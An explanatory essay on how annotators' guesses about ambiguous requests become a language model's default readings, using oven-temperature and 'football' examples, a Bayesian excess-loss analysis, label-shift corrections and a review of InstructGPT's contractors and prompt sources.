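# When the People Who Made the Instruction Data Differ from the People Who Use the Model

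## How instruction data teaches a model to interpret requests

A large language model is a program that generates text. Its developers first train it on a vast body of writing, much of it from the internet, to predict the next word or fragment of a word. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model grammar, facts and a wide range of styles, but does not make it an assistant that responds to requests. Developers do that by training it on a much smaller body of instruction data, which pairs requests with written answers or with people's ratings of answers. The people who produce this data are called annotators. The people who send requests to the model after its release are its users, and they are mostly different people, often in other countries and lines of work.

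An annotator who answers or rates a request has to decide what it means. Training turns many such decisions into the model's habits, which may not suit users who mean something else. For example, many Americans asked "What temperature should I set the oven to?" would assume the user is baking a cake and answer "350", in degrees Fahrenheit. A German oven has a dial in Celsius that usually stops at 250 or 300, so a cook using one cannot set it to 350.

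### From text prediction to an assistant

A pretrained model may not answer the oven question, since on a web page one question often follows another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3, the pretrained model OpenAI started from, produced four multiple-choice options and no answer.

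About 40 contractors wrote the answers they thought a good assistant would give to some 13,000 prompts. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to reproduce these demonstrations. If the demonstrations answer questions about oven temperature in Fahrenheit, such as "350°F", the model will also answer in Fahrenheit.

Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 further prompts. Four answers to the oven question might be "350°F", "180°C for a cake, 220°C for a pizza", "What are you cooking?" and a page of baking advice. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields thirty-six. The researchers fitted a separate model, the reward model, to these comparisons. It gives every answer a score, and the gap between two scores represents the odds that a contractor would prefer one answer to the other.

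The last step was reinforcement learning. InstructGPT answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted InstructGPT to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained on demonstrations. No person rated these answers. The reward model's scores were based on what it had learned from the contractors' rankings, so those rankings shaped answers to requests that none of the contractors had seen.

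Even small habits in how people rate answers can carry over to the model. OpenAI had told its contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters, and InstructGPT hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the instruction was part of the cause, but they did not test this.

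Other developers follow roughly the same recipe. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers on training with human feedback and found that almost all of those on large language models relied on crowdworkers for training or evaluation. The recipe has since become less strict. *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI's 2025 account of how it updates ChatGPT, mentions ideal responses "written by humans or existing models" and reward signals from several sources. Some demonstrations therefore have no human author, although a model that writes them may well pass on ways of interpreting requests that it learned from earlier annotators.

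### The annotator's guess

Each training example involves a person who wrote the prompt and a person who answered it or rated the answers, and the two may be strangers. InstructGPT's two datasets differ in who wrote most of the prompts. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the roughly 12,700 prompts in the demonstration data, because customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3. An oven question written by a contractor reflects what the contractor imagines people ask. In the ranking data, customers wrote 26,584 of about 33,200 prompts. Those customers had real purposes, but the contractor who ranked the answers saw only the text.

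OpenAI told contractors to infer the prompt writer's intent as best they could and to skip a prompt if its task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor could misread what the customer meant. Suppose a customer who asked about the oven wanted to dry herbs, which takes very low heat. The contractor assumes the customer is baking a cake and ranks "350°F" first. The reward model then learns to score "350°F" above the other answers, and the data contain no record that the customer wanted to dry herbs.

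Raters with similar backgrounds can agree about what a customer wanted and all be wrong, so the roughly 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors does not show that they guessed right. The same problem affects the headline result. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training data showed similar preferences. That is good evidence that the model had not merely absorbed the quirks of a few individuals, but neither group had written the customers' prompts. This matters when a prompt leaves the customer's intent unclear, but hardly matters for a request such as "Write a story about a wise frog", which any competent reader will interpret well enough.

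*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested how supplying the context missing from a request changes raters' judgements of the answers. The study took requests that lacked detail, such as "Is coffee good for you?", and used language models to invent the context as follow-up questions with answers (does the person have hypertension? yes). Three people judged each pair of answers. Across three pairs of models, raters agreed with the majority verdict 66% to 71% of the time when neither they nor the models had the context, and 74% to 76% of the time when both did. The rise was statistically significant for only one pair. In another pair, raters without context preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, but GPT-4o won by 53% to 33% when both the models and the raters had the context. Raters' judgements of quality probably depend partly on the different contexts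 they assume, though the experiment used only 100 requests and the users were invented.

The usual rating task also puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage, because raters compare single replies and a question like "What are you cooking?" only helps the user later in the conversation. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, argue that raters may find a direct answer more helpful even when it is wrong, and that training on such ratings undervalues clarification. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning had the same limit, since each episode ended after one reply. The rule about skipping very unclear prompts presumably made this worse by removing some cases in which a question is the best response.

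Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, also suspect that single-reply ratings explain why models often assume one reading, though they call this speculation. In their example, GPT-4 and Gemini each settle on one meaning of "football" without asking. OpenAI had already told raters, in its guide for InstructGPT's final evaluations, that "football" should not mean American football and that "the president" need not be the American one, but a guide can cover only the readings its writers have thought of.

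### What a request leaves open

Intent here means what a person wants from a request, including what they do not say. People leave things out to save effort or because they do not know a detail matters. An underspecified request omits something the right answer depends on. The oven question omits the dish, the scale on the dial and whether the oven has a fan. Fan ovens usually need a setting about 20°C lower.

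*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) distinguishes between questions that lack a necessary component, questions containing a word or reference that could point to several things, and questions whose meaning varies with perspective or level of detail. The missing dish is a missing component. "The oven" might refer to a kitchen appliance or a laboratory one, and "temperature" might call for an exact figure or just "moderate".

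Not every gap in a request creates a separate interpretation. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) treats an interpretation as a precise rewording of the question that allows an unambiguous answer, and requires different interpretations to lead to meaningfully different answers. By that standard, a question about oven temperature doesn't need to specify sponge cake or muffins if both bake at 180°C, but it does need to specify cake or pizza because they bake at different temperatures.

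Estimates of how often requests are underspecified depend heavily on the label used. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 3,580 requests from five evaluation datasets, and it marked 18% as incomplete but fewer than 2% as ambiguous. Herlihy and colleagues also used a language model as classifier, and found that more than 23% of 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, were missing something that made a high-quality answer difficult. For InstructGPT, contractors marked 7.9% of the prompts in the reward model's training set as ambiguous. A contractor might not mark the oven question as ambiguous, because every word in it is clear and a reader who immediately thinks of cake may not notice that anything is missing.

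*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies AI systems that carry out research for a user, sorts responses to such a gap by whether the system asks a clarifying question, states an assumption and goes ahead, or gives no sign of noticing it. In the oven example, these responses would be "What are you cooking?", "For a sponge cake in an oven without a fan, 180°C" and a bare "350°F".

The last of these most plainly shows a default reading, which is the interpretation a model adopts when the request does not settle the matter. Defaults can be useful. An assistant that asked about the dish, the dial, the fan and the altitude before giving a number would soon lose its users, and in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects models to fill in some details on their own, especially when they carry out tasks. But one default has to serve everyone who gives no further detail. OpenAI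 acknowledged a version of this problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, writing about ChatGPT's personality that with 500 million people using the product each week, "a single default can't capture every preference."

### How users can differ from annotators

A default learned from annotators can fail because of a shift in intents, meaning that users want different things, or want them in different proportions. If annotators ask about ovens when they bake, the model can sensibly guess that they are making a cake. Technicians in a soil laboratory may type the same words, but they use ovens to dry samples at a little over 100°C, and an answer meant for a cake would spoil their measurement.

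In a shift in wording, users want the same things as the annotators but ask for them differently, so the difficulty lies in recognising what they want. A British cook who wants the temperature for a cake may ask what to set "the cooker" to, meaning the appliance with the oven in it. An American annotator could take that to mean a slow cooker, and an Indian annotator a pressure cooker.

Users may also want the same thing as the people who wrote the instruction data, and ask for it in the same words, but need a different answer. This is a shift in what satisfies a request. For the same sponge cake, an American needs an oven temperature of 350°F and a German needs 180°C. The same problem arises with public rules, where the stakes are higher. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) gives the example of a user in Germany who asks a model about unemployment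 insurance and gets an answer based on American rules.

These differences often occur together (a German soil laboratory would combine at least two of them), but they need different fixes. More examples of British English would help a model understand "cooker", but wouldn't help it tell which dial a user has in front of them when the message gives no hint.

### Misunderstanding and disagreement

A model can interpret a request correctly and still answer it badly. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public statement of how its models should behave, distinguishes misunderstanding a task from execution errors. Deleting all the files in response to "clean up my desktop" is a misunderstanding, whereas correctly interpreting a request for a cake's baking temperature but giving the wrong number is an execution error.

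Raters who agree on what a user meant may still prefer different answers, and this can be mistaken for misunderstanding. Two raters may both see that a question is about a cake, but one prefers "180°C" and the other a paragraph on preheating. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined such disagreements by hand in two datasets of human ratings. It attributed 20% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 22% in the other to underspecified prompts, where the two answers addressed different valid interpretations. For example, when a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software), one answer described itself as a server and the other displayed the line at which a user types commands. Disagreement over length was about twice as common, at 38% and 44%, and a single disagreement could have several causes. Differences over meaning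 are therefore a substantial minority of rater disagreements, and not every disagreement is evidence about intent.

Differences in taste, however, are hard to separate from differences in interpretation. A rater who prefers a simpler explanation may like simplicity, or may have guessed that the person asking is a beginner. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) adds that ambiguous language can lead groups of annotators to read the same text in systematically different ways, so a gap between groups' ratings does not by itself show that their values differ. Training tends to hide both kinds of difference. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as decisively when raters had split as when they had agreed. If three out of five raters picture a cake and two picture a pizza, the model may learn to answer for cake as confidently as if all five had agreed.

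### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of study can show whether annotators' guesses cause trouble for users. Records of who wrote and rated the data can establish that annotators and users differ, but not that the difference changes any answer. Training experiments come closest to showing cause, because researchers can change the annotators or their data and hold the rest fixed, but they usually do so with smaller models than the ones people use. Audits of released models show which country's or culture's conventions a model defaults to, but a default of "350°F" could come from American recipe sites in the pretraining text as easily as from an annotator. Paired tests, which put the same request in another language or dialect, isolate the effect of wording if the two versions mean the same thing. Studies with real users can show whether people get what they wanted, although a failure may have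 causes other than a misread request. Comparisons of specialists with general raters show where a profession interprets requests differently than other people do. Trials of remedies are useful even when the cause is uncertain, because they show whether a change helps.

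## The Bayesian account of learned defaults

A model asked only to "Explain the rules of football" has to choose which game to explain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given evidence, gives the best guess based on how often people want each game and how often people who want it would use those words. If annotators and users differ in either respect, the best guess for annotators can be badly wrong for users, and the size of the error can be calculated.

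### Intents, wording and utility

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) formalize this in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. A person expresses an intent, i, in a prompt, x, and the model returns a completion, y. A utility function, u(i, y), measures how well the completion serves the intent. Utility depends on the intent and not on the prompt, because an explanation of touchdowns is little use to someone who wanted to know about corner kicks, whatever words they typed.

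The prior, p(i), is how common each intent is before anyone has read the request. The term p(x | i), the probability of x given i, is how often someone with that intent would type that prompt. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, p(i | x), which is how likely each intent is once the prompt is known:

p(i | x) = p(x | i) p(i) / Σⱼ p(x | j) p(j)

The sum runs over every intent that could have produced the prompt, so that the posterior probabilities add up to one.

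An annotator who compares two completions implicitly infers an intent i from the prompt, then prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(u(i, y₁) − u(i, y₂)), where u is utility and σ is the logistic function. A utility gap of zero gives a 50% chance of preferring y₁, and a large gap in its favor makes that preference nearly certain. Pitis and colleagues argue that most rating tasks involve a spread of possible intents rather than just one.

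They also prove a bound that separates misreading a request from misjudging the answers. Let z be the context missing from the prompt, Δ the true difference in utility between two completions, and Δ̂ and p̂ the reward model's estimates. Then

|Δ(x) − Δ̂(x)| ≤ Σ p(z | x) |Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)| |p(z | x) − p̂(z | x)|

where Δ(z) is the difference in utility once the context is known. The first sum is the error the reward model would make even if someone supplied the context. The second is the error from giving the wrong probabilities to the possible contexts. A wrong probability adds more to it in a context where the reward model estimates a large gap in utility between the two completions, whichever of them is ahead.

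The utility function does not depend on who the user is. Modeling a shift in what satisfies a request therefore requires either a separate utility function for each group or a finer list of intents, in which "unemployment insurance in Germany" and "unemployment insurance in the United States" are different entries. With the finer list, the shift in what satisfies a request becomes a shift in intents.

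### What a model learns from annotators' readings

Pitis and colleagues use one set of probabilities for everybody. To compare two populations, we use pₐ for the annotators' probabilities, pᵤ for the users' and q for the model's.

Suppose developers train the model on annotators' prompts, each paired with an intent, using log loss. This charges the model −ln q(i | x), so it pays nothing if it gave the right intent a probability of 1, and about 2.3 if it gave it 0.1. On a given prompt the average loss is

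−Σ pₐ(i | x) ln q(i | x) = H(pₐ) + KL(pₐ ‖ q)

H is the entropy of the annotators' posterior, a loss that even a perfect predictor incurs because the same words can carry different intents. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i | x) ln [p(i | x) / q(i | x)]

which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Training can only reduce the KL term, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, q approaches the annotators' posterior. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, use the same argument for networks that estimate hidden quantities in scientific models.

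Users then send the same prompt. Their intents follow pᵤ, so the average loss is H(pᵤ) + KL(pᵤ ‖ q), and since q has become pₐ, the excess over the best achievable loss is

KL(pᵤ(i | x) ‖ pₐ(i | x))

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is large when users often mean something that has low probability under the annotators' posterior, and infinite when they mean something that has zero probability.

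Chatbot developers rarely have labelled intents, but the argument also applies to demonstrations. The model learns by log loss to reproduce written answers, and an answer about touchdowns shows that its writer took "football" to mean the American game. If the writers were guessing at someone else's intent, the model approaches the distribution of their guesses, right or wrong.

This is a form of amortized inference, which *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes as training a model to approximate a distribution of interest. A statistician who keeps p(i) and p(x | i) separate can replace the prior when the population changes and recompute the posterior. The network has learned only the result of the calculation. The annotators' prior came in through the proportions of the training data, and the finished network has no setting for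 changing it. The model can still respond to cues in the prompt, but if its users change from mostly American to mostly Nigerian and type the same words, its answers stay the same.

### A worked example

Suppose that, among annotators who ask about American football or soccer, 70% want American football and call it "football" 90% of the time. The other 30% want soccer and call it "football" only 20% of the time. Out of 100 such requests, 63 use "football" to mean American football and 6 use it to mean soccer. A model that learns from these requests gives American football a probability of 63/69, or about 0.91, when it receives "Explain the rules of football".

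Among users, 90% want the association game, and people call both games "football" 90% of the time. Out of 100 requests, 9 use the word for the American game and 81 for the association game, so the right probability for the American game is 0.10. The model's excess loss is

0.10 ln(0.10 / 0.913) + 0.90 ln(0.90 / 0.087) ≈ 1.88 nats

If the model has the users' prior but keeps the annotators' wording, the American game accounts for 9 uses of "football" and the association game for 18. The model then gives the American game a probability of 0.33, with an excess loss of about 0.15 nats. This remaining loss comes from the shift in wording. The model still treats "football" as a sign of the American game because annotators who wanted the association game seldom used the word.

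| | Annotators | Users | Users' prior, annotators' wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want the American game | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Call the American game "football" | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Want the association game | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Call the association game "football" | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Probability of the American game, given "football" | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Excess loss among users (nats) | 1.88 | 0 | 0.15 |

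The loss attributed to each shift depends on which is corrected first. Correcting only the wording lowers the model's probability for the American game to 0.70 and leaves an excess loss of 0.79 nats. Wording then appears to account for 1.09 nats, compared with 0.15 if the annotators' prior is corrected first. Each shift's effect on the odds is the same in either order. The model's odds on the American game are 10.5 to 1 and the right odds are 1 to 9, which differ by a factor of 94.5. The prior contributes a factor of 21 and the wording a factor of 4.5.

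The loss also doesn't measure how many users the model misunderstands. If a model that always answers its likelier reading gave the American game a probability of 0.91, it would explain that game and fail 90% of users. At 0.33 it would explain the association game and serve 90% of users, as many as at the correct 0.10. That result is partly luck, because if 80% of users wanted the association game instead of 90%, correcting the prior alone would leave the American game at 0.53, and the model would still give most users the wrong rules.

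The bound from Pitis and colleagues shows where this error comes from. An explanation of the right game scores 1 and an explanation of the wrong game scores 0. The true difference in utility between explaining American football and explaining association football is 0.10 − 0.90, or −0.80, while the model's estimate is about +0.83. The first sum in the bound is zero because the model correctly matches each explanation to its game, so the whole error of 1.63 comes from the probabilities it gives to the two intents.

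### How a cue overturns a default

A cue scales the odds between two intents. If people who want the association game are k times as likely to include some detail as people who want the American game, that detail divides the odds on the American game by k, as long as it is independent of the word "football" once the intent is known.

The model's odds start at 10.5 to 1 in favor of American football, so k has to exceed 10.5 before association football becomes the more likely reading. A British spelling elsewhere in the message might have a k of 5, which would lower the probability of American football from 0.91 to 0.68, and the model would still explain that game. A mention of the user's local club in Leeds might have a k of 100, which would lower the probability to below 0.10. Users whose intent differs from the default therefore have to supply a strong cue, often without knowing that they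 need to, while other users need none.

The model must also have learned how much a cue reveals about the user. If no annotator ever mentioned Leeds, that knowledge has to come from pretraining, which could also be the source of the default itself, instead of the instruction data. Some models have made poor use of evidence about the user even when they had plenty. In *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2024) found that the performance of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, stayed constant as more information became available. Gemma 2 is now old, and the result does not establish a limit on current models.

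### Correcting for a different mix of intents

Someone who knows the users' prior can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the derivation for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. It assumes that people with the same intent word it the same way in both populations, so that p(x | i) does not change. Bayes' rule then gives two expressions for it:

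p(x | i) = pₐ(i | x) pₐ(x) / pₐ(i) = pᵤ(i | x) pᵤ(x) / pᵤ(i)

The terms pₐ(x) and pᵤ(x) are the same for every intent, so rearranging gives

pᵤ(i | x) ∝ pₐ(i | x) × pᵤ(i) / pₐ(i)

where ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. In the football example, the American game gets 0.913 × 0.10/0.70, or 0.130, and the association game gets 0.087 × 0.90/0.30, or 0.261. Rescaling gives the American game 0.33, as before.

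If nobody knows the new prior, unlabelled cases from the new population may be enough to estimate it. Saerens and colleagues start from the training prior, correct the probabilities for each new case, average them to get a new estimate of the prior, and repeat until the estimate settles. They tested this on a neural network trained on two equally common classes of artificial data. When one class made up only 10% of the test cases, the procedure estimated its share at 14.7% and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Using the true prior gave 94.0%.

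*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) estimates the new prior from how often the classifier predicts each category. In the paper's example, a hospital trains a pneumonia detector in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and in January the detector flags 5% of patients. One can calculate the real rate from that 5% and the detector's error rates on the training data. This requires that the disease looks the same in both months, that every category in the new data also occurs in the training data, and that the classifier's outputs distinguish the categories at least somewhat.

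Such an estimate can be badly wrong if users word their requests differently from annotators. A crude classifier might label every request containing the bare word "football" as American and every other request as association. On the annotators' data, it labels 90% of requests for the American game and 20% of requests for the association game as American. If a is the share of users who want the American game, and users word requests as annotators do, the classifier should label 0.9a + 0.2(1 − a) of their requests American. In the example, 10% of users want the American game, so this share would be 27%, and solving for a would give the correct 10%. But these users say "football" in 90% of requests whichever game they want. Solving for a then gives 100%, and correcting the model with that estimate would make it more wrong than before.

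Lipton and colleagues warn that the assumption fails when an unobserved variable affects both the category and the observation. A user's country is such a variable because it influences both which game the user wants and what they call it. Lipton and colleagues suggest testing whether the reweighted training data resemble the new data. The test would need more evidence than one word, because a population made up entirely of American football fans would also say "football" 90% of the time.

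*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier in the presence of concept drift* offers a partial solution by dividing each category into subclasses and assuming that only their shares change. Americans asking about soccer and Britons asking about football would be separate subclasses, each with stable wording. Reweighting still cannot restore an intent that was absent from the training data. If no annotator ever meant Gaelic football, there is no probability to scale up. Chatbots are harder to correct because there is no fixed list of possible intents, and a single correction for all users would only replace one default with another.

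### Why the majority reading wins

So far the model has carried a probability for each reading. Reinforcement learning rewards it for answers, and that can turn a modest majority into a rule. Suppose 60% of people who type a prompt mean A and 40% mean B, and an answer earns a reward of 1 when it fits. If the model answers A with probability π, its expected reward is

0.6π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.2π

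This is highest when π is 1, so the model should answer A every time. Drawing a reading from the posterior would split the answers 60 to 40.

For a single guess, always answering A is the better policy. It satisfies 60% of requests, whereas drawing from the posterior satisfies 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. But always answering A fails everyone who means B, even if they repeat the request.

The penalty that keeps a model close to its demonstration-trained version weakens this effect. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the earlier version's odds of answering A by exp(reward gap / β). If the earlier version answered A 60% of the time and raters also preferred A 60% of the time, the fitted reward gap is ln 1.5 and the new odds are 1.5 to the power 1 + 1/β. The model then answers A 69% of the time when β is 1, and 99% of the time when β is 0.1.

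Hu and colleagues showed the difference between maximizing reward and matching a distribution by asking GPT-J, an older open model, for random integers between 0 and 100. Its choices were heavily skewed towards certain numbers. Reward-maximizing training taught it to produce valid numbers but left them skewed, because every valid number earned the same reward. When the model was trained to match an even distribution instead, its divergence from that distribution fell from 3.37 to less than 0.0001. Similarly, if raters are equally happy with an explanation of either kind of football, reward training may leave in place any preference the model had from pretraining.

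An answer that covers both readings could serve people better than a guess at either one, but raters may not prefer it. Pitis and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, note that the usual way of fitting a reward model follows the Borda rule, which scores an option by how often it beats the alternatives and less by how much people gain from it. Suppose 60% of people mean A. A full answer to A is worth 1 to them and nothing to the rest, while a shorter answer covering both readings is worth 0.8 to everyone. The shorter answer has the higher expected utility, at 0.8 against 0.6, but if each rater picks the answer that better suits their own reading, the full answer to A wins 60% of comparisons.

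### Requests unlike the training data

The excess-loss formula treats the model's output as the annotators' posterior. This is a reasonable idealization for requests like those in the training data, but the model may do something else with unfamiliar ones. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for amortized inference, contrasts that approach with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slower family of methods that computes each posterior afresh. When MCMC works properly, it returns the posterior implied by the assumed model, even if that model is wrong. An amortized network can drift from that posterior and give an answer that matches no coherent Bayesian update. If the language model does the same, the excess loss is KL(pᵤ ‖ q) for some unknown q, and surveying the annotators would not be enough to calculate it.

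Schmitt and colleagues measured such errors in cases with a known right answer. They trained a network to estimate averages from simulated data, then tested it on data from altered simulations. Errors generally grew with the size of the alteration, and both a wrong prior and a wrong account of how the data arise caused errors. In a model of reaction times in psychology experiments, the network agreed closely with MCMC on clean data but differed considerably when lapses such as mind wandering contaminated 10% of the responses, though its estimates could still look legitimate.

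Schmitt and colleagues could detect some of this by comparing the network's internal summaries of new data with those of its training data. In the averaging task, the smallest sufficient summary revealed changes in the prior but missed other changes to the simulation. A larger summary revealed those too, but made the errors in the estimates bigger. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025) go further in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, using unlabelled real observations to learn how the simulation differs from reality. These are scientific problems with a handful of numerical unknowns, so they are at best an analogy for a chatbot, but they suggest that an unfamiliar dialect could cause a different kind of error from confidently assuming the wrong sport when a user says "football".

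### Training on true answers or on best guesses

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested language models more directly, on a task with an exact Bayesian solution. An assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, who has fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. After each of five rounds, the assistant sees which flight the user preferred and can update its estimate of those preferences. Two of the researchers, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), summarise the method in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* as training language models to mimic an optimal Bayesian model.

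*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined three versions of Gemma 2 from that work: one with no extra training, one trained on the flights users actually preferred, and one trained on the Bayesian model's recommendations, which were sometimes wrong. On held-out conversations, the version trained on the Bayesian model's recommendations agreed with that model 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on users' actual preferences. The version without extra training was close to the chance rate of one in three.

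The measure favours the version trained to copy the Bayesian model, but that version's mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the Bayesian model, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Bayesian model's second choice and 17% to its last choice. For the version trained on true answers, the figures were 48% and 26%.

In theory, training with log loss on enough true answers should produce nearly the same model as training on the Bayesian model's recommendations, so the gap between the two probably reflects limited training. A likely reason for the gap is that early in a conversation, the user's true choice depends on preferences not yet revealed, which makes it a noisier training target than the Bayesian model's recommendation, which depends only on the evidence so far.

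An annotator who infers a stranger's intent from a prompt is also making a best guess from the available evidence. If the finding carries over, a model might learn annotators' guesses, and the assumptions behind them, more readily than users' real intents. The experiment cannot confirm this. Of its four test sets, one was unaltered, one had the evidence reordered and two had random choices added. None changed the mix of preferences among users, so the experiment did not test the effect of a shift in the user population.

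Both trained versions were also more decisive than the Bayesian model. They assigned their chosen flight an average probability of 74% and 72%, while the Bayesian model assigned its own choice 46%. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that the language models may be less sensitive to fine degrees of uncertainty. The comparison is weak evidence of overconfidence, because the 46% comes from a formula with adjustable sharpness and the Bayesian model's choice matched the user's 81% of the time in the final round.

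### What it means for a model to have a prior

In the football example, the prior is the share of annotators who want the American game, which is 70%. When researchers speak of a model's prior, they often mean that the model behaves as if the American game were the more common intent. Its behaviour on one prompt cannot reveal both the annotators' prior and how they use the word. A probability of 0.91 for the American game could come from a prior of 70% and annotators who mostly reserve "football" for that game, or from a prior of 91% and annotators who use the word equally for both. Distinguishing these cases requires more prompts with different wording.

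A stronger claim is that the network holds such a quantity internally and uses it. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested for this by training linear probes, which are simple readouts, to recover the Bayesian model's beliefs about the user from the network's internal activity. The probes recovered these beliefs fairly well from the middle layers of both trained versions, and more accurately from the one trained on the Bayesian model's recommendations.

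A belief that can be read from a model's internal activity may not affect its answer, so the researchers also altered that activity to insert a different belief. They then measured how well the recommendation changed, or stayed the same, as the Bayesian model's would. The version trained on Bayesian recommendations scored 0.77, while the version trained on true answers scored 0.52, close to chance. Inserting the first version's beliefs into the second raised its score only to 0.61, so better beliefs explain part of the gap, and better use of them probably explains some of the rest.

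When the researchers fed the decoded beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight, agreement with the Bayesian model rose from 69% to 78% for the version trained on true answers, but only from 84% to 86% for the version trained on Bayesian recommendations. The version trained on true answers evidently contained information that it did not fully use. This comparison is stronger evidence than the intervention result, because the intervention altered layers and words that the researchers had chosen to suit the version trained on Bayesian recommendations.

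The "prior" in these tests was the model's belief about one user after four rounds of choices, not a standing assumption about what most people want. The results partly support the idea that a language model can hold and use beliefs about the person it is serving, at least in a highly structured task. They do not show that instruction data leaves a separate record of the annotators' 70% anywhere in the network, and a model can have a strong default for the American game without such a record.

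## Who wrote and rated the data, and who now uses the systems

The football calculation used invented shares of annotators and users. Doing it for a real system would require knowing who wrote the requests, who answered or rated them, and who sends requests today. Developers rarely publish all of this. InstructGPT is the best-documented early case. OpenAI reported the nationalities of some contractors, the source of the prompts and part of the rating guide.

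### InstructGPT's contractors and customers

OpenAI found its 40 or so contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Of these, 19 answered a voluntary, anonymous survey: 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Those percentages fit 18 answers to the nationality question, with four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries, including Albania, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. About nine in ten respondents had a university degree. The contractors who did not reply may have been different. Ouyang and colleagues describe the whole team as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, so it may have included a larger share of Americans than the survey found.

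OpenAI chose these people partly because they agreed with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers to customers' prompts, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement or more with their own flags and rankings. Once hired, contractors could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. A Bangladeshi contractor who went through this process may have read ambiguous prompts much as OpenAI's staff did, so nationality alone is a weak guide to the assumptions in the data.

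The screening may have mattered less than that suggests. The separate group of contractors whose preferences resembled the training team's had never taken the test. The researchers also divided the training contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose rankings they had been trained on. The contractors' preferences therefore seem similar overall. But both checks cover every kind of prompt, so a disagreement over the meaning of "football" would barely affect the totals.

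The customers were a narrow group too. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist whose first members were its own employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the group towards OpenAI's own networks. Their prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, not finished products. A language classifier marked about 96% of roughly 110,000 prompts as English, and OpenAI thought the true share might be 99% or higher.

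Contractors wrote 11,295 of the demonstration prompts and customers wrote 1,430, but the contractors thought of fewer than 11,295 different requests. Some of their prompts consisted of an instruction followed by worked examples, and OpenAI made several training prompts from one instruction by changing the examples. Contractors based other prompts on the uses that people had described when they applied to join the waitlist, so these prompts reflect contractors' ideas of what early applicants wanted.

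### What skipping a prompt removes

OpenAI told its contractors to skip very unclear prompts, which could leave their uncertainty out of the data. Suppose ten contractors each receive "Explain the rules of football". Four know both games and skip the prompt because they can't tell which one the customer means. Five think only of American football and one thinks only of association football, so the data contain five answers about the American game, one about the other, and nothing from the four who noticed the ambiguity. A model trained on these answers would strongly favour the American reading, though only half the contractors assumed it.

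Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many prompts the contractors skipped. Some doubtful prompts were clearly not skipped, since contractors marked 5.1% of the prompts in the demonstration training data as ambiguous and judged the intent unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so it is usually impossible to tell from the data whether another person would have read the prompt differently.

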